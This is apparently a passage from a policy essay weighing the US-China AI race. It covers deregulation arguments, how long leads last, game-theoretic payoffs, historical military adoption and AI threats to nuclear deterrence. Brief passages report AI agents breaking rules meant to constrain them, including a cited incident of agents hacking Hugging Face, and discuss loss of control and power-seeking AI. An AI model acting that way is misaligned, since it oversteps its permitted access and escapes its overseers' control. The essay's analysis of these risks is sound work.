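The model fits the United States and China only loosely. It gives every team the same odds at the start, but the United States is known to have far more computing power. It also treats each team as a single decision-maker, but in the United States several competing companies choose their own precautions, so the relevant number of teams, *n*, may be closer to five than to two. In the model, the losers' precautions have no effect, yet a badly secured Chinese or American system could do great harm even if it came second.

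The model also caps enmity, *e*, at 1, but some people would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, which puts their enmity above 1. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could come to see AI as some people saw communism when they said "Better dead than Red". If the formula still applied at *e* = 2, two rivals with that level of enmity would choose a safety level of 0.25.

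Two other assumptions matter more for policy, and both can be tested against evidence. One is that finishing first settles the contest, and the other is that precautions slow a team down.

### The regulation sacrifice

The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, coined the term "regulation sacrifice" for the belief that a state must drop safety rules in order to win the AI race. People who hold it think that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any danger that oversight would prevent in the near term. They expect to restore the rules later, from a position of strength. Abiri does not ask whether "arms race" is the right name for the contest. He asks whether deregulation would deliver the security that its supporters promise, and he finds that they need three premises:

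- A burst of speed produces a lead that rivals cannot soon erase.
- Rules slow development enough to affect who is ahead.
- Being first adds more to security than lightly governed development takes away.

He rejects all of them. His evidence is strongest on the first, at least for ordinary commercial leads.

### How long a lead lasts

There are reasons to expect an American lead to last. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, export controls keep the best chips from Chinese companies, and customers find it expensive to switch once they have built a supplier's AI into their software.

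Abiri counters with Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. During 2024 the gap also fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Meanwhile, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, and its AI companies raised $109 billion in private investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China.

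Both countries have released several generations of models since then, so these figures are evidence of how fast a gap can close, not of how large it is in late 2026. A government also can't use them to work out how many months ahead it is. Suppose a leader scores 50, 80, 95 and 98 out of 100 on a test in successive years, and a follower gets the same scores a year later. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 15 and then to 3, while the follower stays twelve months behind. The best models were approaching full marks on MMLU and MATH by the end of 2024, which probably explains part of the convergence. The Arena percentages have another weakness because they depend on where the rating scale starts, which is arbitrary.

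If a score has no ceiling and progress speeds up, a constant delay of six months can also correspond to a growing gap in points. A defence ministry should care mostly about the delay in months, because it wants to know how soon its rival will have the same capabilities. A chatbot company may care more about the gap in points, because its customers choose between the models available that day.

A follower has several ways to catch up. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance fell about 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. Developers openly released about two thirds of the foundation models of 2023, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reportedly trained a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 for $6 million, when American competitors were spending roughly $100 million. Abiri notes that the full cost of development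 was probably much higher. A follower can also train its own model on the leader's answers, which is called distillation. Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, so it can keep the lead small while leaving the leader in front indefinitely.

### What rules cost

The claim that rules slow companies down is harder to dismiss. The American Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year, according to a study that Abiri cites, and 90 per cent of small banks reported higher compliance costs. In AI, the security assessments that China has required for public generative AI services since 2023 delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by about six months, a long time in a field where companies replace their best models several times a year.

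Abiri sets a range of cases against this, mostly from other industries:

- Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision in a "regulatory sandbox". Firms in it got authorisation 40 per cent faster than usual, and those that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.
- The US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review of a new drug from 26.6 months to 9.9, after Congress set deadlines and let it charge fees to pay for reviewers.
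- IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it took to clear data for use by about 60 per cent.
- California's rules on zero-emission vehicles helped to create the market in which Tesla grew.

These cases show that good administration makes rules less burdensome, but they are weaker evidence that rules impose no burden. A sandbox makes existing rules easier to deal with, and the firms that get through it may have been better investments to begin with. IBM adopted its standards voluntarily and measured the benefit itself. Cutting drug review from 26.6 months to 9.9 is a great improvement, but an AI company would consider a 9.9-month wait disastrous. Abiri says a meta-analysis of 58 studies found that environmental rules consistently boost innovation. He also cites a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness, and that more modest conclusion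 seems a safer basis for an argument about AI.

The comparison with Europe supports neither side very well. Anu Bradford, a law professor on whom Abiri relies, attributes Europe's lack of large technology companies much more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour laws than to its strict digital laws, which opponents of regulation often blame. She grants that digital rules impose real costs, especially on small firms.

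China's record is better evidence, because it involves the same technology and the country that would supposedly gain from American restraint. Chinese models closed most of the measured gap with American models in 2024, while their makers had to pass government assessments before release. Once officials had standardised the paperwork, most of the leading models cleared the process within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Chinese companies might have moved faster without the rules, and Beijing had already dropped a plan for blanket licensing, partly to help them. The rules also deal largely with political content, so China's record is weak evidence of how much testing for dangerous abilities would slow developers. But it does show that compulsory checks before release do not necessarily make a country fall behind.

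Some arguments for deregulation also treat leads and delays inconsistently. If rivals can erase a six-month American lead within a year, American companies could presumably make up a six-month delay just as easily. Someone who thinks such a delay would be fatal must believe that small differences in timing can become permanent.

How much a rule slows companies down also depends on what it requires. Reporting serious accidents takes some staff time but need not delay a release, while waiting for a regulator's approval could delay every release. A delay that applies equally to all American companies doesn't change which of them is ahead, so it matters only in competition with foreign companies. Much of the pressure to skip tests comes from domestic competitors, and a national rule can relieve that pressure without an agreement with China.

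### Whether speed brings security

The security argument for speed draws on an old idea in the study of war. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski argued that a large imbalance of power favours peace, because the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. On this view, American superiority in AI would deter China even if the United States never used it.

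Abiri replies that deregulation creates dangers that the lead does not deter. He expects cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation in the near term, then help for small groups that want biological weapons, and in the long term AI systems that nobody can control. A criminal who uses an American model to attack an American hospital benefits from the country's lead. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems already break rules meant to constrain them, and cite reports on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

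But safeguards differ too much for one answer to cover them all, and the regulation sacrifice is least convincing when it treats them as a single burden. Companies that make DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and dropping those checks would make terrorism easier while doing almost nothing to speed up AI development. Testing before release can catch serious faults, but it delays the product. Copyright limits on training data may slow companies down, and they have little to do with national security.

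### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is that one lead will last, even though leads usually fade. People who favour racing think a decisive strategic advantage could follow if AI systems took over AI research.

A delay of a few months could have large consequences if AI progress speeds up. If capability doubles every *d* months, a country that is *L* months ahead has 2^(*L*/*d*) times its rival's capability. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of a year, that is about 1.4 times. If AI research sped up until capability doubled every month, the same lead would mean 64 times. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has a good unit for capability in this sense. The follower would still reach the leader's earlier level six months later unless the leader used the interval to stop it.

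Many Americans fear that an authoritarian state with such power would end free elections and make its rule permanent. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises a version of this worry from the blogger Scott Alexander. He suggested that calls for caution would mostly slow down the United States and its most careful companies, leaving less careful people elsewhere to decide whether the world survives and whose values shape it.

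Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe two more arguments for speed in *Against racing to AGI*, though they reject the conclusion. The first is that AI that does what people want could cure diseases and make everyone richer, so waiting for it delays those benefits. The second is that alignment research may depend on having advanced models to study and to use as researchers, in which case slowing the industry would also slow safety research.

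Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that a "healthy lead" makes a country safer because it can spend some of the lead on alignment at the critical moment. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him, since the leader's safety rises with its lead when capabilities are public. But in the model, that lead comes from greater capability, not from dropping safeguards. A country that drops a safeguard to gain four months, and later spends four months on precautions, ends up with its original lead after taking an extra risk. This would be worthwhile only if precautions did much more good later than they do now, which Aschenbrenner's emphasis on the critical moment implies.

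Formal analysis does not always support restraint. RAND, an American research institute, modelled the choice between the benefits of moving first and dangers such as loss of control and war. Its researchers concluded that incentives would probably continue to favour acceleration, but acknowledged that their model omits much of the present race.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that someone in favour of racing might assign. They then lower the payoff when both states race, because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone, because a decisive advantage is uncertain. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter:

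| One state's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff in the case for racing | After counting the dangers | After doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | Refrains | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Refrains | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Refrains | Races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the case for racing, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. With the final payoffs, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival refrains, but it gets 1 instead of 0 by racing if its rival races. Racing is still never the worse choice, so these payoffs alone do not show that restraint is wise.

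The rest of the argument is that a rival's choice depends on one's own. A state that races persuades its rival that the danger is real, which makes the rival more likely to race. If the numbers are taken literally and racing makes the rival certain to race, then racing is worth 1. Restraint is worth 3 times the probability that the rival also refrains, so it is the better choice if that probability is above one third. With the payoffs in the case for racing, the probability would have to be above two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race regardless of what one does, because they think no real state fits that description. They also say that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's domination, which would weaken the case for racing even against such a rival.

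The claim that safety research needs rapid progress is a weak argument for racing. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of testing models for dangerous behaviour, which is of little use if a company will not stop when a model fails. Even solving alignment would not stop a government from starting a preventive war or misusing an obedient AI.

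A small lead in AI may not give a country a decisive advantage. AI far better than anything that exists today might defeat a country equipped with today's systems, but the leader would face a rival that was only slightly behind. If each improvement is a small step, the leader may need to be fifteen steps ahead, and it is hard to get that far ahead when a competent spy agency is stealing the technology. On a five-level scale of security, outside experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, while stopping the best-equipped states requires level 5. A desperate rival could also sabotage or bomb data centres.

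Self-improving AI is the obvious exception, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a state has a decisive advantage only if it still controls its AI. Very rapid progress makes loss of control more likely, so the leading state is most likely to lose control when its lead is growing fastest. This lowers the value of racing, but someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy could accept the reply and still want to go first, and nobody yet has evidence that would settle how hard alignment is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

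Rendall and colleagues object to Aschenbrenner's plan on political grounds. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without going to war to prevent it, even though China has nuclear weapons and Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Washington would then have to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses, and want a safety regime when nobody could force it to accept one. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States. The argument that a rival has worse values assumes that the winner's own values would survive victory, and there is less reason to believe this of a government that dropped its checks in order to win.

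If the United States gained a lead that fell short of domination, it would have to decide what to do with it. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks supporters of racing what they would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. If they would stand by while China caught up, they would have taken the risks of a race for very little. In *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz notes that the United States could not impose the governments it wanted in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite its great military superiority, and China is far stronger than either. If neither country can gain a decisive advantage, a race could end in a standoff like the Cold War, leaving both better armed but no safer.

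The case for racing is strongest if four uncertain conditions all hold: AI speeds up AI research enormously, the leader keeps control of the resulting AI, spies fail to steal it, and the leader is willing to use its advantage before losing it. This is possible, but a government that drops safeguards today accepts the risk of doing so whether or not these conditions are met.

### Why the safeguard stays dropped

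A country's lead in AI disappears as its rival copies, buys, steals or independently discovers what it knows, but restoring a safeguard takes deliberate work. Legislators have to pass a repealed law again, and a regulator that has lost its expert staff has to replace them. Companies that have planned around quick releases will oppose both.

The competitive argument against the safeguard also grows stronger as the lead shrinks, so a government that dropped testing when it was a year ahead will find it harder to restore testing when it is a month ahead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two full enemies who have reached a safety level of 0.5 both wish they had stayed at 1, but either would expect to do worse by raising its safety first. Legislators might still restore a dropped safeguard after an accident that frightens the public.

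Restoring a safeguard later would not undo all the harm from dropping it. If a company skips a test and publishes a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, a later law can require tests of new models, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, developers quickly built many other models from it.

Anyone who plans to win first and restore the rules afterwards has to restore them while still ahead. Most of the American lead on Chatbot Arena disappeared in the thirteen months to February 2025, and legislatures often take longer than that to pass a complicated law.

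## Whether military power needs a few technologies or a changed society

The arguments for racing assume that a state can get AI first, as the United States got the atomic bomb first. If military strength comes from a few pivotal technologies like the bomb, a government can develop them in guarded laboratories without changing schools, firms or courts. But competition affects much more of society if strength comes from using new technology widely and well, because a state has to change how it teaches and taxes people, promotes officers and regulates companies.

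The answer affects which values a race puts at risk. If military power depends on a few pivotal technologies, the danger lies mostly inside the secret project and depends on who controls the weapon and who can check their power. If it depends on broad adoption, any law or custom that slows the spread of a technology also weakens the military, so rivalry could put pressure on privacy law, labour law and much else. A state may also need both, for instance a bomb to survive and a productive economy to have influence.

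### Japan and China after the gunboats

In the mid-nineteenth century, Western navies forced Qing China and Tokugawa Japan to open their ports. Both governments then tried to catch up.

From about 1861, Qing officials followed a policy they called self-strengthening. They opened an arsenal in Shanghai and a shipyard at Fuzhou, and in the 1880s they bought two German-built battleships that outclassed anything in the Japanese navy. They kept the old tax system, the regional armies and the civil service examinations in the Confucian classics. Zhang Zhidong, a governor-general, later summed up the idea as "Chinese learning as the foundation, Western learning for practical use." In 1894 and 1895 Japan sank or captured most of China's northern fleet and beat its armies in Korea and Manchuria. China gave up Taiwan and promised an indemnity worth more than two years of government revenue.

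Japan is Dafoe's main example of a society that competition forced to change. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he describes Commodore Matthew Perry arriving in 1853 with armed steamships that could move against the wind, and promising to come back with more. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government took power in the name of the Meiji emperor. It sent people abroad to learn industrial skills and took apart the social order. It abolished the lords' domains in 1871 and introduced conscription and a land tax payable in cash in 1873. By 1876 it had ended the stipends of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, and their right to wear swords. The stipends had taken roughly a third of government revenue, so Japan could hardly pay for both the samurai and a new army. When some samurai rebelled in 1877, a largely conscript army defeated them.

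Historians dispute the usual lesson that China bought weapons while Japan changed its society, and that only Japan's approach works. Benjamin Elman has argued that the defeat of 1895 made thirty years of Chinese work look worse than it was. By his account, the Shanghai arsenal at least matched Japan's main naval yard into the 1880s. Other historians point to burdens that had little to do with Confucian values. The Taiping civil war of 1850 to 1864 killed some twenty million people, the central government collected a very small share of national output in tax, and China's southern fleets mostly stayed out of the war with Japan.

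Japan also started from a better position than the word "feudal" suggests, with widespread literacy and busy national markets. Dafoe's claim that the Japanese had lost the technology of firearms is too strong. Lords kept matchlocks in their armouries and farmers used them against wild animals, although Japan had missed two centuries of improvements to firearms.

These objections weaken the claim that China lost because it kept its values. They do less to weaken the claim that organisation matters more than equipment, because weak taxation and fleets that would not fight together are failures of organisation. But the comparison cannot show how much of the old order Japan had to abolish. Japan ended both the samurai's stipends and their right to wear swords, though only the stipends competed with the army for money.

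*National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) notes that, similarly, many European states failed to copy Napoleon's mass army even after his string of victories, because it threatened the hierarchy within their own armed forces. Prussia relented after he crushed it in 1806, and its reformers rebuilt the army and abolished serfdom.

### The atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence for the pivotal-technology view. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion between 1942 and 1945, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of the roughly $820 billion in US output over those four years. At its peak it employed some 130,000 people, while nearly 12 million Americans were in uniform.

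The political scientist James Fearon explains in the Perry World House collection why nuclear weapons have such large effects. Before 1945, a state's safety depended on how its forces compared with its enemy's, and therefore on its population and economy. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army, so North Korea, with 2 per cent of China's population, is quite secure against invasion. China tested its first bomb in 1964, when it was a poor farming country that had recently been through a famine.

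The American bomb project relied more on existing industry than its cost suggests. It could finish in about three years because the country already had chemical companies such as DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium reactors, and dams in the Tennessee Valley to power the uranium plants. The countries that followed knew that a bomb was possible, and China had Soviet help until about 1960. A closed project can succeed without changing society if the country already has the necessary industry or can get what it lacks from abroad.

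### Weapons that need a new way of fighting

The Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* summarizes the work of Dupuy, an American soldier and military historian. He found that, except for strategic nuclear weapons, no single weapon had altered the balance of power until armies built a tactical system around it. He counted only six systems, from Alexander the Great's to the German blitzkrieg, in which weapons and tactics fitted so well that armies won decisively with few losses. He also found that average daily casualty rates in battle had mostly fallen since 1600, although weapons had become far more lethal, because soldiers changed the way they fought.

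In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz set out a theory of adoption capacity, which distinguishes the money an innovation requires from the reorganisation an armed force needs to use it. Rich powers tend to keep their lead when money is the main obstacle, but smaller or younger forces can overtake established ones when the main obstacle is reorganisation. Nuclear weapons required a lot of money but comparatively little reorganisation, while aircraft carriers required a lot of both. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but fell behind the United States and Japan, partly because its air force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the following two decades.

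Stephen Biddle gives more weight to skill. The Dupuy Institute reports that he sorted theories of victory into three groups, based on numbers, better technology and how commanders use their forces, and considered none of them empirically proven. In *Military Power* (2004), he favours a method that European armies worked out in the last years of the First World War, in which troops spread out, use cover, move in small groups and coordinate with artillery. Armies that master it can survive against much better weapons. The method also depends on junior leaders who make their own decisions, so in this case military competition favours a habit that free societies already value, though a ruler who fears a coup may not want officers like that.

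### What electricity did to armies

Horowitz compared AI to electricity in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), describing AI as an enabler with many applications, unlike a missile or a tank. If he is right, the relevant precedents are the technologies that changed whole economies.

Jeffrey Ding has built a theory of national power on such cases. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review published by the International Monetary Fund (Wellisz, 2024), Ding holds that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology across many sectors rather than by dominating a few leading industries. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914, but Ding attributes America's rise to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through ordinary factories. He thinks a broad supply of competent engineers contributed more to this than a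 few brilliant inventors did.

Ding and Dafoe (2023) apply the idea to war in *Engines of power*. They expected electricity to affect armed forces in many small ways, after a long delay, and partly through the factories that supplied them. Inventors produced the dynamo in 1866 and the transformer in 1886. Over the following decades, electricity changed military communications, fortifications, transport and the control of weapons, and let factories produce more.

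Britain, which had a strong civilian electrical industry, made much more military use of electricity than Russia did. The Russian military pioneered the use of electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but it lacked the engineers and factories to exploit electricity across its forces. Russia did keep pace with Britain in adopting submarines, which appeared in the same period but had few uses. Poverty or a rigid military culture therefore cannot easily explain why Russia fell behind in electricity.

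Ding and Dafoe use this to dispute the common view, which Horowitz shares, that commercially driven technology spreads quickly and narrows the gap between armed forces. An army can buy a generator without using electricity throughout its operations. A few cases cannot prove a general law, but the distinction between owning a technology and using it throughout an organisation applies directly to AI. A ministry can download an open model in an afternoon but may need years to connect it to its supply records.

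Daniels and Chang also expect AI to change what power consists of. Before industrialisation, they say, the best rough guide to a group's military power was the number of people it could arm. Afterwards, factories and raw materials also mattered. They expect state power to depend increasingly on data, AI specialists, computing power and organisations that can use them. AI could also raise the value of things a state already has. They suggest it may favour authoritarian states, which already collect detailed records on their own people.

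That is the most direct way broad adoption could make a society lose something it values, because it would reward surveillance. But records of what citizens buy and where they go are of little use for finding submarines or planning aircraft repairs. Domestic surveillance strengthens a state's military only if the armed forces need that kind of data, and much of what they need comes from satellites, sensors, maintenance logs and exercises.

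Broad adoption need not threaten values in general, either. Britain and the United States electrified without giving up elections or a free press, and many of the measures that speed up a technology's spread, such as training more engineers or agreeing on technical standards, are harmless. If AI takes as long to spread as electricity did, governments will have decades to find out which rules actually slow it down.

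### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

The view that military power depends on broad adoption of AI would matter much less if AI produced a single weapon as decisive as the atomic bomb. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a possible "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defences, disables enemy command systems and outperforms everything an enemy has. Such a weapon would have to defeat nuclear deterrence to work against the United States or China.

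A nuclear deterrent rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. To remove that capability, a state would have to destroy or disable an enemy's weapons before they could be used, or intercept them in flight. The main ways it might do this are cyberattack, better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles, and missile defence. Automated research is a fourth, since it could help develop any of the other three.

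In the cyber version, an AI breaks into the enemy's command system and disables it. Fearon replies that states can cut these systems off from outside networks much more thoroughly than they do now, and protect radio orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The damage would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

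In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) describes how better searching might endanger submarines and mobile missiles. Drones could follow missile launchers on land while algorithms combine information from many sources almost immediately. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines as they leave for the open ocean.

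He also explains why it might fail. A launcher can move after a drone sees it and before a missile arrives. Small underwater vehicles have little power, and communicating through seawater is difficult. Even monitoring the British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

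AI can also help the side that is hiding. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) questions the old hope that AI would give commanders a complete view of the battlefield, and suggests that AI may be more useful for deception. A defender can build decoys and randomize its movements. Fearon relays a suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

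A disarming strike would have to be almost perfectly reliable. If an enemy has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9 per cent lifts the total to about 90 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of retaliation. These figures assume that each weapon's fate is independent of the others. A failure in the enemy's command system could disable many weapons at once, which is why cyberattack worries people more than a hundred separate hunts. But a hidden fault in the attacker's plan could also spare many weapons at once, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation.

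Missile defence has the same problem, and an enemy can also bypass it. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys are cheaper than interceptors. Fearon notes that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory, the way traffickers smuggle drugs and Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it was concerned about American missile defences.

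He responds to the prospect of automated research by arguing that ideas must still pass through engineering, factories and training before they become weapons. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They say that asking whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon accepts that some imaginable powers, such as control over the minds of an enemy's officers, would defeat any deterrent. He thinks such powers make policy discussion pointless, because no defence could exist and no government could be trusted to hold them.

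Fearon has the stronger argument as long as AI has to work through physical equipment. The attacker needs large numbers of new sensors, interceptors and missiles, and an enemy that sees this buildup can respond with decoys and more hiding places, which are usually easier to build. His argument is weaker if the attack needs almost no new equipment or comes as a complete surprise. Nobody has shown that such an attack is possible, and the people who worry about superintelligence do not claim to know what it would look like.

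The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reaches a related conclusion, that winning the race to AGI is worth less than supporters of racing suppose. It argues that the winner will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that if AGI threatens deterrence, it puts international security in grave danger whoever wins.

Fear of losing a deterrent can do harm even if the deterrent would survive. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Horowitz expects states that doubt they could retaliate to take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces than states that are confident they could. A government that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes of a war may let machines decide sooner, or authorize local commanders in advance to launch.

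In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely signaled an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. A system that acted on its own warning would have left no one to make that judgment. A contest over a few weapons could therefore destroy one value, human control over killing, without changing the rest of society. Horowitz also gives reasons for hope: armed forces want weapons that work, leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

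### What broad adoption can still win

If nuclear deterrence holds, it also limits what broad adoption can achieve. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decided the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker.

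Conventional strength still matters in contests over places that neither side would risk its cities to hold. Fearon mentions drones, which helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine slow the Russian advance. Taiwan is the obvious case for the US and China. Fearon warns that if China got AI-enhanced targeting first, it could disable American forces early in an attack on the island. He guesses that once more than one state has such AI, it would generally favour defenders, because attackers expose themselves by crossing ground. He also suspects that the most important military effects of AI may come from making arms production far more efficient. That would require solving political and organisational problems, and he thinks success would depend more on the abilities of a society and its government than on having AI first.

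In a RAND report, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view. They break warfare into contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence, and find that the US military might need to change important parts of how it traditionally operates to exploit AI.

The contest between quantity and quality shows why. In ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an account of the RAND report, a large swarm of simple drones beats a force of better ones according to a mathematical model from the time of the First World War. The classic version is Frederick Lanchester's. Suppose that side A has *A* drones, each with effectiveness *a*, and side B has *B* drones, each with effectiveness *b*, and that any drone can fire at any enemy:

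1. Each side loses drones at a rate set by the other side's total firepower, so *A* falls at the rate *bB* and *B* falls at the rate *aA*.
2. It follows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays the same throughout the battle.
3. If that quantity is positive, A still has drones when B has none. If it is negative, B wins.

In Lanchester's model, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so a side with three times as many drones wins unless each enemy drone is more than nine times as effective. If this is right, an armed force built around a few very expensive aircraft and ships has to change what it buys, how it trains and which companies supply it. But according to the Dupuy Institute, Biddle noted that nobody had found empirical support for Lanchester's theory. Real drones also have limited range, and a defender can jam many of them with one device. The model is a reason to take numbers seriously,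 but it cannot be used to calculate how many cheap drones are worth one good one.

### How the two armed forces are adopting AI

American experience so far suggests that money is not the main obstacle. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds, according to press reports. Daniels and Chang had expected such difficulties. They note that the US Air Force preferred bombers with crews to long-range missiles until President Eisenhower intervened, and that AI has its own requirements, including clean, well-labelled data and new ways to test systems whose workings are hard to interpret.

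Software has spread faster. In the American campaign against Iran in February 2026, planners used a commercial model to help select targets, which fits Ding and Dafoe's claim that armed forces draw on civilian industry. The Pentagon did not have to build a frontier model in a closed laboratory, but it became dependent on a private company, which can have its own views about how its product should be used.

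China has had considerable success with selected weapons. American aircraft carriers sailed near Taiwan unopposed in the crisis of 1995 and 1996. According to Robert Work, the former US deputy defence secretary, whose account the Dupuy Institute summarises, China then studied the American performance in the 1991 Gulf War, built networks of guided missiles, learned to attack American communications, and developed what it calls "assassin's mace" weapons against particular targets such as carriers. Work believes that China can now contest the US military on land and sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. This looks like self-strengthening that worked, but China was also becoming the world's largest manufacturer during those decades, so its weapons had an industrial base that the Qing arsenals lacked.

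Chinese planners want to go further. The country's 2019 defence white paper said that war was evolving towards "informationised" warfare, which depends on networks and data, and that intelligent warfare, which relies on AI, was approaching. China also has advantages that Ding and Dafoe would consider important. Its companies make most of the world's small commercial drones, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology judges that China is ahead in spreading AI through society.

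The Chinese military's weakness may be command. Chinese military writers have complained for years about "five incapables" among their officers, who supposedly cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. The army also gives political officers authority alongside commanders. If Biddle is right about the value of initiative, more AI will not fully make up for these problems. But AI could also let Beijing avoid them by giving central headquarters enough information to direct units without trusting the people in them.

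None of this evidence comes from a war between the two countries, and both governments keep their most advanced systems secret. The visible evidence looks more like slow, uneven adoption than a race to build one weapon. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, considers deterrence and the projection of force, but also the resources behind national power and the ability of states to understand and adapt to change. OpenAI sells AI to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in this broader view, but the histories of Japan and of electricity also support it.

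### Armies that need fewer people

Rulers' need for soldiers has been one check on their power. A government that gets its strength from a few machines can lose that need without changing anything in schools, shops or churches, so it won't necessarily leave its citizens' lives alone.

In *Forged Through Fire* (2016), John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth argue that rulers who needed large numbers of people to fight often had to give them political rights in return. In ancient Athens, for example, the poor rowed the warships and had a vote in the assembly. A ruler who could hire mercenaries or rely on a small warrior class had less reason to bargain.

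Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found something similar in taxation. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), they compared twenty countries over about two centuries and found that governments raised taxes on the rich most sharply when they mobilised mass armies. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. They attribute such increases to the argument that if the state conscripted the sons of the poor, fairness required it to tax the rich more heavily. In related work with Massimiliano Onorato, they traced the mass army itself to technology. Railways allowed states to move and supply millions of soldiers, and accurate long-range weapons later made such armies less useful.

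If AI further reduces the need for soldiers, it could weaken both mechanisms. A government that fights with drones does not have to ask most families for anything, and those families have less to withhold from it.

There are good objections to the idea that mass armies give citizens political power. Mass armies have served dictators, including Hitler and Stalin, as well as democracies. Japan introduced conscription in 1873 and did not give all adult men the vote until 1925, so half a century of military service gave ordinary Japanese very little political power. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a great war. People can also bargain with their taxes, labour and votes, and they keep that leverage as long as the government depends on a working economy. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and its elections and courts did not collapse. Before modern AI, American citizens had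 already lost most of whatever power the mass army gave them.

It is also unclear whether AI will remove soldiers from the battlefield. Ukraine has used drones more inventively than almost any other country, yet in 2024 it lowered the minimum conscription age from 27 to 25. A war fought with cheap drones also needs factory workers, mechanics and programmers, who could gain some of the bargaining power that infantrymen lose.

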